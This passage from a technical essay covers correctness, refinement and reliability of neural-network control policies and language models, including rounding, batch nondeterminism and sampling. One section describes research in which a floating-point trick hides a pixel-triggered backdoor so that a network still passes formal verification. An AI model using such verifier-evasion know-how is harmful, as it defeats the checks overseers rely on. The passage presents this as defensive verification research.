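The criterion gives only a yes or a no, but competence domains also make it possible to compare two policies that both fail. For deterministic programs, P′ is more correct than P with respect to R when

dom(R ∩ P) ⊆ dom(R ∩ P′).

This ordering is relative correctness, and "more correct" includes "equally correct". P′ must be correct wherever P is correct, but it may behave differently there. For example, K is more correct than N with respect to R on the six whole-number distances, even though K drives one cell and N drives two when two cells are free.

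A retrained network can be more correct than the old one without refining it. The network ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 3) differs from N at only one whole-number distance, d = 0, where it stands still. It does not refine N, because it does not reproduce N's crash, but it is strictly more correct with respect to R. Benabdelali and colleagues cite the result that P′ refines P exactly when P′ is more correct than P with respect to every specification. One of those specifications is P itself, and to be correct with respect to it, P′ must copy P wherever P has an output, which safer braking does not require.

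Many pairs of programs cannot be ranked by correctness. In one of AlBlwi and colleagues' examples, a program must return s³ + 3 for s = 1, 2 and 3. The candidate s³ + s + 2 is right only at 1, s³ + s + 1 only at 2, and s³ + s only at 3, so none is more correct than another. The candidate s³ + s² − 3s + 5 is right at 1 and 2, so it is more correct than the first two. It is not more correct than s³ + s, despite being right at more inputs, because it is wrong at 3.

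### Reliability under every distribution

Benabdelali and colleagues define the reliability of a program as the probability that an input drawn at random from dom(R) falls in the competence domain. Reliability therefore depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the program. If all six distances are equally likely, the reliability of N is 5/6. It is 0.6 in a traffic jam where 40% of the time no cell is free, and 1 on a road where a cell is always free.

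If P′ is more correct than P, it is at least as reliable under every input distribution, because the inputs that P′ handles correctly include all those that P does. The converse also holds. Suppose P′ is at least as reliable as P under every distribution, and P handles some input x correctly. Under the distribution that always produces x, P has reliability 1, so P′ must too, which means that P′ also handles x correctly. Relative correctness is therefore the ordering to use when nobody knows which inputs a policy will receive.

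A single reliability figure cannot replace it. On the real interval [0, 5], N is safe from 1 to 5. Compare it with

Q(d) = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 3) + ReLU(d − 4),

which is safe from 0 to 4. Above 4, Q commands a speed greater than 3, the highest that R allows. Under a uniform distribution both policies have a reliability of 0.8, yet neither is more correct than the other. If half of all inputs lie below 1 and none above 4, N drops to 0.5 and Q rises to 1. If half lie above 4 and none below 1, the figures swap.

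Most engineers would still prefer Q, whose only fault is driving too fast when more than four cells are free, to N, which crashes. Neither reliability nor relative correctness can express that preference, because R separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones but does not rank the unacceptable ones by harm.

N and Q also complement each other, since a controller that uses Q for d < 1 and N for d ≥ 1 is safe on the whole interval. Building it requires knowing both competence domains, or at least a boundary that separates N's failures from Q's.

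### What an update can lose

Retraining usually aims to raise the average score, which improves reliability under one distribution. Relative correctness is stricter because it requires the new policy to handle every input that the old one handled. Researchers who study model updates call an input a negative flip if the old model gets it right and the new one gets it wrong. An update without negative flips makes the new model more correct than the old one.

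Recent measurements show how much the two standards differ. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive open-weight language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. Each model always output its most probable next token, so it gave one reproducible answer per question, as relative correctness for deterministic programs requires. Here R pairs each question with its acceptable answers, and accuracy is reliability under a uniform distribution over the benchmark.

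| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Right before the update | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | GSM8K | +35.6 | 657 | 32 (4.9%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (24.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |

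In all 30 comparisons, the new model got some questions wrong that the old model had answered correctly, so by this standard no update produced a more correct model. Accuracy fell in only one comparison. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions, where Sheng and Lu had the models answer without reasoning first. The definition still counts these as losses. A deterministic model that guesses correctly gives the same answer every time it receives exactly that input, and a user may have come to rely on it.

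These are language models answering exam questions, but driving policies can also get worse with further training. *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model trained further by reinforcement learning in simulation, got its best results after two rounds of this training. With more rounds, its success rate fell from 55.09% to 45.12%, which the paper attributes to the policy forgetting what it had learned about scenes. A more correct policy is at least as reliable under every distribution, so a fall in success on the same set of test drives shows that the later policy was not more correct, unless the difference was due to chance. A rise on those drives would not have shown that the later policy was more correct.

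According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips in image classifiers are most likely when an update adds new classes. The new classes can reduce the correct class's margin over the others, and then a slight shift in the decision boundary can overturn a formerly confident answer.

Several methods try to limit negative flips. One, which *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) attributes to Xie and colleagues, starts with the constraint that the negative flip rate be zero or below a constant. With the limit at zero, this is relative correctness on the available samples. The method then relaxes the constraint into an extra training term that pulls the new model towards the old one's answers, which discourages negative flips but cannot rule them out.

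Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do offer a guarantee. They compute a region of weight settings around the old network in which every setting keeps a chosen score within a limit, then move any proposed update into that region. In their experiments the score is the error rate on the earlier task, which is an average and can stay the same while the failures move to different inputs. Replacing N with Q keeps the error rate at 20% under a uniform distribution, but the vehicle is no longer safe at any distance above 4.

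Another option is to keep the old model as a fallback, much like switching between N and Q. Sheng and Lu tried having the old model answer the 10% of requests that looked riskiest. In three trials of risk signals that compare the two models, overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. The switch between N and Q works because the boundary at d = 1 is known. Nobody has such a boundary for exam questions, so the fallback also discards some of the new model's correct answers.

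### Other measures called coverage

Domain coverage concerns how much the policy gets right. Software testers, machine learning engineers and regulators also use the word "coverage", but usually for how much the tests or the data reach. N can get a perfect score on each of the other measures below.

| Kind of coverage | What must be covered | When N has full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Every line of code | After one test, at d = 5 |
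| Neuron coverage | Every hidden neuron, by activating it | After one test, at d = 5 |
| Activation patterns | Every combination of active neurons that can occur | After tests at d = 1, 2 and 5 |
| Training-data coverage | Every kind of situation in the operating domain | When all six distances appear in the data |
| Domain coverage | Every input in dom(R), by an output that R allows | Never, because N fails at d = 0 |

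Statement coverage is a weak measure of test quality even for ordinary programs. Al Blwi and colleagues argue that running every part of a program is neither necessary nor sufficient for an adequate test. *Silent Success* cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes of 31,000 test suites for five Java systems, in which they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection after controlling for suite size. Coverage is even less informative for a neural network, because the code that computes the network's output usually runs the same lines for every input.

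Neuron coverage was meant to fill that gap. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, and describes many later variants. Most of them measure which parts of the network the tests reach. Three tests cover every activation pattern that can occur in the braking policy: neither hidden neuron is active at d = 1, only one is at d = 2, and both are at d = 5. N is safe in all three tests. But the pattern at d = 1 also applies at d = 0, where N outputs the same speed even though the speed limit falls from 1 to 0. Neuron coverage does not involve R, so it cannot detect this change. A survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), reports experiments on larger networks in which coverage correlated weakly with robustness, and adding inputs that raised coverage did not necessarily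 make a network more robust.

Al Blwi and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the specification. The semantic coverage of a test suite consists of the inputs it tests and all inputs outside the detector set. For N, the suite {1, 2, 5} covers everything except 0, while the single test {0} has full coverage because N fails only on 0. A policy can therefore still have failures when its test suite has full semantic coverage, but the tests would reveal all of them. Computing semantic coverage requires the detector set, which is already enough to determine whether the policy meets the criterion.

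Regulators of safety-critical systems also ask whether the data cover the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), following the objectives of the European aviation safety agency EASA, divides this coverage into completeness and representativeness. Data are complete if they include every combination of conditions, and representative if those combinations occur in the right proportions, so a dataset can be complete without being representative. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) criticises completeness checks that list the relevant entities and characteristics but ignore their statistics.

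Data with both properties can still produce an unsafe policy. Suppose the training examples show the speed min(d, 3) at all six distances, in the same proportions as real traffic, and that 1% of them have no free cell. N is wrong by 1 on those examples and correct on the rest, so its mean squared error is only 0.01. Training could easily stop at that error. More representative data would not help if the dangerous case really is that rare.

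Recorded data are more useful for checking the specification. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. The first is how much of the operating domain the recorded driving scenarios cover, and the second is how much of the recorded driving falls under the scenario categories that engineers have defined. The second measure can reveal gaps in dom(R), since the specifier has probably left out any situation that vehicles keep recording but no category describes.

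## Is a trained network a function?

The domain-coverage criterion is equivalent to refinement only for a policy that gives at most one output for each input. A network with fixed weights seems to qualify at once, since it is just a formula. Spelled out, that argument has four premises:

1. The architecture and weights define one function on lists of real numbers.
2. The deployed program computes that function.
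3. Repeated runs on the same input agree.
4. The output depends on nothing but the stated input.

If the program computes a slightly different function from the formula, the coverage test still applies to the program, but a proof about the formula may be false of it. If repeated runs disagree, or something besides the input affects the output, the program is not a function of its input at all. The coverage test can then pass a policy that sometimes does something forbidden, as it passed the policy W. (Some policies sample their actions or keep a memory by design. The failures below are accidental.)

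### The formula gives an output for every input

A network is a chain of layers of the form f(Ax + b). Multiplication, addition and the usual activation functions always give exactly one result, so the first premise holds by construction.

The rule that turns scores into an action also has to handle ties. Bollig defines argmax as returning a set, because several outputs can share the highest value, and the classifier then takes the lowest-numbered member. Without a tie-breaking rule, a policy that gives "forward" and "left" the same highest score has two possible actions for that input.

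Since the formula has an output everywhere, it always meets the condition that P must give an output on all of dom(R). For a network N, the criterion reduces to

(x, N(x)) ∈ R for every x in dom(R),

and all of its content lies in whether R allows the output. This is also a limitation. An ordinary program can raise an error when its input makes no sense, but a feedforward network has no way to decline unless its designer reserves an output that means "stop".

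The deployed program can still fail to give a usable output. Computer arithmetic has a largest finite number, and a result beyond it overflows to infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity produces a "not a number" marker, which cannot be used as a speed or a score. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) points out that proofs about the formula cannot rule out such overflows, or faults like invalid memory accesses.

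### Rounding can invalidate a proof

Computers store most real numbers only approximately. In 64-bit double precision, the stored value of 0.1 is slightly too large and the stored value of 0.3 is slightly too small. Multiplying the stored 0.1 by 3 gives 0.30000000000000004, which exceeds the stored 0.3.

Suppose each road cell is 0.1 metres long, three cells are free, and a policy multiplies 3 by 0.1 to command a movement in metres. The rule allows at most 0.3 metres. The formula gives exactly 0.3, but the program's result is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres higher. That excess is smaller than an atomic nucleus and has no practical effect, but the program still violates the rule, because R either contains a pair or does not.

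The braking policy N(d) = 1 + ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 3) avoids this problem. For any double-precision distance from 0 to 5, every intermediate result that the ReLUs don't set to zero is exactly representable, so the program and the formula agree. With trained weights, the intermediate results are rarely all exact.

Tiny errors matter when a decision is nearly tied. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked image classifiers that had been verified as robust. They darkened each image until it only just passed verification, found a nearby image on which the top two classes almost tied, and then randomly changed its pixels by around 10⁻⁷. They used 32 handwritten digits and 32 small photographs, and ran each on five implementations of the same convolution layers.

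In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that was inside a region the verifier had declared safe but that the program classified differently. The five programs used the same weights but had different counterexamples. The one with the largest rounding errors, which used a fast method called Winograd convolution, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and the others failed in 8 to 18 each.

The verifier is a numerical program too, and its rounding can hide a violation. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of rounding. Evaluated from left to right in double precision, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020.

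"Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier" describes a small network with a neuron whose largest value is ω − ω + 1, where ω is so large that ω + 1 rounds to ω. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The verifier's general-purpose solver added the terms in a different order and got 0, so the verifier missed one of the network's two classes entirely. The verifier was wrong for all 8,500 combinations of constants tested, with each of three solvers.

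Zombori and colleagues then attached this network to a digit classifier as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, in this case a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05. The combined network passed verification just as the original had. They argue that verification should cover the network as computers actually run it, with floating-point numbers and additions in any order.

Both attacks require someone to choose the inputs or weights maliciously. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also measured the risk for normally trained networks. Murray tested a certifier that uses exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. At the usual perturbation sizes, a search found no nearby image that refuted a test image's certificate. Counterexamples appeared only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸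 and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors are large compared with the differences between scores. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. On two harder datasets, the same change produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

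A developer who trained the network in-house can therefore worry much less about rounding than a regulator who receives the weights from a supplier.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's certifier starts from a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast one class's lead over another can change as the input changes. In exact arithmetic, an image is robust within a distance ε if the top class leads every other by more than Lε. No such constant exists for the program, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore bounds the rounding error separately and requires

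lead > Lε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ bounds the error at the image itself and E₂ bounds it at every image within ε. The stricter test certifies fewer images:

| Dataset | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic (%) | Certified, allowing for rounding (%) | Same, with added measurements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
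| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The measurements in the last column are made before deployment by comparing the network with a more precise run of itself, which gives tighter error bounds. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the inputs are large in total compared with the perturbation, so the worst-case rounding error is large compared with Lε. The size of the network is not the cause, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture and loses only 1.16 points.

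All these networks use 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the method certifies nothing.

### Compilation and quantisation

A trained network is translated several times before it becomes machine code. Absar (2026), in *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories*, describes these translations as refinement steps. (MLIR is a toolkit for building compilers.) The source can specify a matrix multiplication without fixing the loops, the memory layout or the order of addition. Each stage of the compiler fixes some of these choices. Because refinement is transitive, the machine code refines the source if each stage's output refines its input.

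This works only if the source leaves the choices open. The formula over the real numbers leaves none open, because it is a function with exactly one output for every input. One such function refines another only if the two are equal, so machine code whose result differs from the formula's in even the last digit does not refine it.

Absar discusses the same difficulty for the sum a + b + c. A compiler may compute (a + b) + c or a + (b + c), and with 8-bit numbers the results can differ. Either both must be correct, or the programmer must weaken the contract by setting a flag that permits reordering. With the flag set, the source stands for a set of possible results, and choosing one is a proper refinement. A safety proof for the source must then cover the whole set. Absar notes that MLIR has no built-in place for the proofs each step would need, and that compiler writers rely on code and tests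 instead.

Quantisation changes the function more drastically. It stores weights or intermediate values in fewer bits to save memory and time. For example, the policy that drives min(d, 3) cells satisfies v ≤ d for every real distance d from 0 to 5. If an engineer quantises its input by rounding to the nearest whole cell, a distance of 2.6 becomes 3, and the vehicle drives 0.4 cells too far. Tests at whole-number distances still pass because rounding doesn't change those inputs.

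Rounding down instead keeps the vehicle within the rule. The quantised policy then refines R, but not the original policy. An engineer should therefore check a quantised network against R directly, because a proof for the original does not apply to it.

The check must also use the number format of the deployed system. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) call 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ a "precision detector" because it equals 1 in 64-bit floating point and 0 in 32-bit. A neuron that computes this sum could make a network behave well in a 64-bit test and badly on a 32-bit device.

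Quantisation can also remove rounding errors if it is used deliberately. Jia and Rinard suggest a scheme in which every intermediate value is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, so exact results are multiples of s₀s₁. If the hardware's error is always less than half of that step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, and the program computes its formula exactly on any hardware that stays within this limit. However, developers have to train and verify a quantised network from the start, and Jia and Rinard found little research on doing so.

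### Repeated runs and the order of addition

A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many parallel units and then combines their partial sums. The grouping affects the result. In an example from the Continental slides, (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³ in double precision, because each 1 is lost to rounding when added to such a large number. Adding the small numbers first, (1 + 1) + 2⁵³, gives the correct 2⁵³ + 2. If the order depended on which unit finished first, two runs on the same input could differ.

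Thinking Machines Lab found this common explanation for language models' variable answers incomplete, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* starts by observing that commercial models vary even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token (a word or part of a word). A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, can give identical results every time for inputs of the same shape, but the variation often arises because the shape changes.

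A developer who runs a request by itself a thousand times may get the same output every time and still see different outputs once the system is in service.

### Other requests in the batch

Servers save time by processing several users' requests together as a batch. The size of the batch affects which kernels run and how they split their sums, so one user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service. The difference is usually in the last digits, but as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, that is enough to change the chosen token when two scores are nearly equal. The model then generates every later token from a different text.

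*CoRun* (2026) defines batch invariance, which rules this out. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's output doesn't depend on what else is in the batch or where the request sits in it. This is a stronger property than giving the same result each time for one shape.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary servers lack this property. They ran the 1,319 GSM8K test problems at three loads: eight at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. The models always chose the most probable token, and only the load changed.

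| Model | Problems with changed text | Problems with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (59.9%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (36.7%) | 16 (1.2%) |

Qwen3's accuracy stayed between 93.71% and 94.01%, so the average barely reflects the changes. They still matter for relative correctness, because an evaluator who compares an old model with a new one at different loads may attribute some of them to the update.

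Harder problems can produce larger swings in accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 8.39 percentage points on four GPUs with the 16-bit format BF16. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation was 1.92 points with BF16 and practically zero with FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits.

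In some systems, the other requests in a batch affect the output directly and not just through the order of addition. Xin and colleagues mention a form of 8-bit quantisation that sets one scale for the whole batch. Suppose a server runs the policy min(d, 3) for several vehicles, and stores the distances in each batch on four evenly spaced levels, from zero to the largest distance in the batch. A vehicle with one free cell is safe on its own, because 1 is then the top level and is stored exactly. If it shares a batch with a vehicle that has five free cells, the levels become 0, 1⅔, 3⅓ and 5. The nearest level to 1 is 1⅔, so the first vehicle drives too far. Real formats have many more levels and smaller errors, but the output still depends on the rest of the batch.

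This problem affects robots that share a server, but not a controller that runs in the vehicle and processes one reading at a time, because its batch size is always one.

### Repairs

One solution is to verify the program itself instead of the formula. In 2023, Manino and colleagues tested this approach on 32 networks translated into C, with 607 safety properties whose correct verdicts they already knew. Nearly half of the properties concerned small control networks trained by reinforcement learning. They ran six leading software verifiers for up to 15 minutes per property, and all six gave a large proportion of wrong verdicts. One likely cause was poor support for C's mathematical functions. About half of the undecided cases were timeouts on the larger networks.

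Verifying the program also ties the result to one implementation. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers of verifiers state which implementations their results cover. The Continental slides announce a verifier that allows for different orders of addition, which would make the result less dependent on the hardware.

Another repair is to make the kernels perform the same arithmetic for a given request every time. The network then computes a function again, though not necessarily the one in the formula. The first versions were slow. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, compared with 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs determinism can cut the throughput of its whole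 batch by 56%.

Newer methods add much less running time. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels but always gives them a batch of the same shape, which adds 5.4% to 6.9%. Xin and colleagues fix only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, while the built-in deterministic modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

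The guarantee covers one model on one deployment with one set of fixed values. Xin and colleagues' system also checks that each choice of kernel is valid, and stops with an error if it is not. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but a brake controller that stops has no output, which counts as a failure under refinement, so it would need a fallback that applies the brakes.

The remaining repair is to treat the network as a relation P instead of a function. P contains the pair (x, y) whenever the program can output y for the input x under some order of addition and some batch. P may have several outputs per input, so the coverage test is not enough and the engineer has to check full refinement.

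Nobody can list all of P, but we can check a larger set that contains it. If every possible output lies within some error E of N(x), we only need to check that R allows everything within E of N(x). Murray's error bound works here because it holds for any order of addition. It is much less useful for large language models, which often run on 16-bit numbers.

In the braking example, suppose the error is at most 0.01 cells. With two free cells, the policy min(d, 3) might output 2.01, so it fails. The more cautious K(d) = ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 4) outputs at most 1.01 and passes at that distance. With no free cells, both of K's neurons output exactly zero and the vehicle stands still. But K fails the check if the engineer uses a uniform error bound of 0.01, because that bound allows a speed of 0.01, so the engineer needs a tighter bound at that distance.

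*TAO* (2025) uses a similar idea to check whether someone else ran a network honestly. It accepts any result within a region around the expected one, and sets that region partly from guaranteed error limits and partly from percentiles of measured errors. Percentiles are adequate for detecting dishonest runs, but a refinement proof needs a region that contains every possible output.

Treating the network as a relation also shows which variations are harmless. If a policy varies between one cell and two when five are free, it still satisfies R, which allows both. But each GSM8K problem has only one correct answer, so in each of the 33 cases where the answer changed, at least one answer was wrong.

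### Being a function is cheap

It is fair to object that establishing that a network is a function achieves very little. A network with random weights is a function, and so is the braking policy N, which drives into obstacles. We still need a requirement to check the function against. For example, an engineer who fixes every kernel in an image classifier still has no definition of a dog.

Even if a classifier is a function, checking it on every possible input is still not feasible. For networks with a single input, Manino and colleagues could measure the error at every 32-bit number from −2 to 3, which is about two billion values. An image classifier that is a function would also need only one run per input, but a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible values.

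## Policies that sample, remember or keep learning

Some policies vary their outputs by design, not just by accident through rounding and batch size. A language model draws its next word at random, a recurrent network carries information over from earlier readings, and an adaptive flight controller changes its own weights during flight. Two runs of such a policy on the same current input can give different outputs, so the domain-coverage test is not valid when applied to the current input alone.

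The remedy is to treat everything the output depends on as part of the input. A sampling policy is a function of the input and a random draw. A policy with memory is a function of its history of inputs, and a policy that learns is also a function of the data it has learned from. The coverage test works again for each of these functions, but the domain is much larger.

### Sampling within a rule

A sampling policy computes a probability for each possible action and then draws one of the actions. The first step is an ordinary function from inputs to probability distributions. Suppose a braking policy G drives min(d, 3) cells, except that at d = 0 it stands still with probability 0.99 and drives one cell with probability 0.01.

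Ordinary refinement ignores the size of these probabilities. For G to refine R, R must allow every speed that G can draw. At d = 0, G can draw a speed of 1, which R does not allow, so G does not refine R. Sampling only among the speeds that R allows would not break refinement.

A coverage test on the distances alone would pass G, as it passed the policy W. With finitely many actions, that test requires the probability of an allowed output to be above 0 at every input, whereas refinement requires it to be 1. An engineer who can tolerate rare failures needs a threshold between the two.

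### Refinement in expected values

McIver and Morgan develop a suitable ordering in *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*. It applies to pGCL, a small programming language with both probabilistic choice, which has stated odds, and demonic choice, which has no stated odds, so anyone reasoning about the program must assume the worst. According to *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs* (2020), Kozen had already given a semantics for programs with random choices, and McIver and Morgan restored demonic choice to the language. Specifications need demonic choice to leave options open.

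Dijkstra's weakest precondition uses conditions that are either true or false, which pGCL replaces with expectations. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) defines an expectation as a function f that assigns a non-negative real number to each program state. For a program P and a starting state x, wp(P, f)(x) is the expected value of f when P finishes, in the worst case over the demonic choices. If f is 1 in safe states and 0 in all others, wp(P, f)(x) is the minimum probability that P, started in x, finishes in a safe state.

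Q refines P when, for every bounded f and every starting state x,

wp(P, f)(x) ≤ wp(Q, f)(x).

In other words, as McIver puts it in a set of slides, Q satisfies all the properties of P. These properties are lower bounds on expected values.

To apply this to the brakes, let S be the specification "safe with probability at least 0.98". Written as a program, S picks any speed that R allows with probability 0.98, and any speed from 0 to 3 with probability 0.02. Both picks are demonic. At d = 0 the only allowed speed is 0, so

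wp(S, f)(0) = 0.98·f(0) + 0.02·m,

where f depends only on the speed and m is its smallest value. For G the expected value is 0.99·f(0) + 0.01·f(1). Since f(0) and f(1) are both at least m, G's value is never the lower one. At every other distance G always picks an allowed speed, which is at least as good as S guarantees. G therefore refines S.

If we raise the required probability from 0.98 to 1, S becomes the original rule R, and its guaranteed value at d = 0 becomes f(0). G then fails. For example, if f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, the guaranteed value is 1, but G's expected value is only 0.99. Ordinary refinement of R is the case where the required probability is 1.

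The bound applies to each input separately, whereas reliability averages over inputs. The original policy N always drives forward at d = 0, so its probability of being safe there is 0. N therefore fails any bound above 0, even if the road is rarely blocked.

Probabilities are enough for a single step, but a sequence of steps also requires expected values. Suppose the second step of a program is safe with probability 0.99 from some states and 1 from others. The probability that this step ends safely then depends on where the first step ends, so we have to take its expected value over the first step. This is why pGCL works backwards. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) describes how a program turns a distribution over initial states into one over final states when read forwards, and one expectation into another when read backwards.

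Expected values can also rank unacceptable outputs by harm, which neither reliability nor relative correctness could do. Let f be 3 minus the number of cells by which the vehicle overruns the free road. At d = 0, the expected value of f is 2.99 for G and 2.97 for a policy that drives three cells with the same probability, 0.01. G therefore meets a requirement of at least 2.98 and the other policy does not, although both break the rule equally often.

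The ordering also keeps the security robot's patrol unpredictable, whereas ordinary refinement could turn it into a fixed route. Suppose the specification is to turn left or right with probability ½ each. A program that turned left more often would turn right less often, so the expected value of "turned right" would fall below ½ and the program would not be a refinement. Only a program with the same probabilities refines this specification. That program and the specification are equivalent as defined in *Theory Algebra*, a collection of machine-checked laws for pGCL, because they give the same expected value for every f.

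McIver and Morgan recommend developing probabilistic systems through several levels of abstraction connected by refinement. Refinement is transitive for these systems too, so a policy that refines a manufacturer's bound of 0.99 also refines a regulator's bound of 0.98.

### A small probability, drawn repeatedly

Suppose G waits behind a stationary truck with no free cell in front. It makes a fresh draw at each step, and the probability that it has hit the truck within 100 steps is

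1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A controller that decides 20 times a second makes 100 decisions in five seconds. The bound in S allows a higher failure rate than G actually has, and a policy that just meets the bound has an 87% chance of hitting the truck in those five seconds. To keep the total risk below 1% over an hour of waiting, the bound would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per decision.

These figures assume that G draws a new, independent random number at each step. If G instead drew one number when it started and used it at every step, it would still drive forward with probability 0.01 at any given step, but the probability of a collision over 100 steps would also be 0.01. To calculate the probability of a collision over a whole journey, an engineer must therefore know how the draws depend on one another as well as the probabilities for a single step.

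### Why a softmax cannot obey a ban

A language model gives a score zᵢ to every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, a positive number that controls how evenly the model spreads the probability. An exponential of a finite number is greater than zero, so every token has a positive probability after every prompt. The product of these probabilities is also positive, so the model can produce any text that fits within its length limit. Whatever its weights, it therefore violates any absolute ban on an output, at every prompt the ban covers.

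Training can make the probability of the banned token very small. With two possible tokens and T = 1, that probability is about 0.01 when the safe token's logit is 4.6 higher and about one in a million when it is 13.8 higher, but no finite difference brings it to zero. At one in a million per token, about 0.1% of 1,000-token responses would contain the banned token.

A mask sets the banned token's probability to zero. Before the softmax, the serving program replaces the token's score with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, and the remaining probabilities increase so that they still sum to 1. Common sampling methods that keep only the highest-scoring tokens also set many probabilities to zero, but which ones depends on the prompt. These methods enforce a ban only if someone proves that the banned token is never among the tokens kept. The same holds at temperature zero, where only one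 token is kept.

Rounding in computer arithmetic creates an exception. In 32-bit numbers, the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to zero, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest score becomes impossible. To rely on this, an engineer would have to prove that the gap is that large for every prompt.

Masking gets harder when the ban covers a phrase. The program has to track the text so far and mask any token that would complete the phrase, including tokens that spell it in an unusual way. It must also leave at least one token available, such as the one that ends the response, because having no output is also a failure. If the ban covers a meaning, such as instructions for a dangerous procedure, the program has no definite list of tokens to mask.

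Control policies have a similar problem if they draw a speed from a normal distribution, which puts some probability on every range of speeds, however high. Cutting the draw off at the free distance d solves this. The policy then refines v ≤ d with any weights, because safety now depends only on the cut-off and the sensor that measures d.

### Histories as inputs

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, which it updates at every step from the previous hidden state and the new input. Its output depends on the hidden state, so it can depend on every input since the network started. A language model's output depends on the text in its context window, including words the model generated.

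For such policies, the inputs of the specification must be histories. The braking rule then contains (h, v) whenever v is at most the last distance in the history h. This rule has far more inputs to cover than the earlier one, though an engineer might read the two as the same. With six possible distances, there are six histories of one reading and about 72.6 million of up to ten readings. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens.

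Memory can make a safe policy unsafe. Suppose an engineer wants to smooth out sensor noise, so the policy averages the last two readings, rounds down and drives that many cells, up to three. On its first step it has only one reading and uses that. If the obstacle stands still, the first two steps go as follows:

| First reading | First move | Second reading | Second move | Second move within the rule? |
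|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | no |

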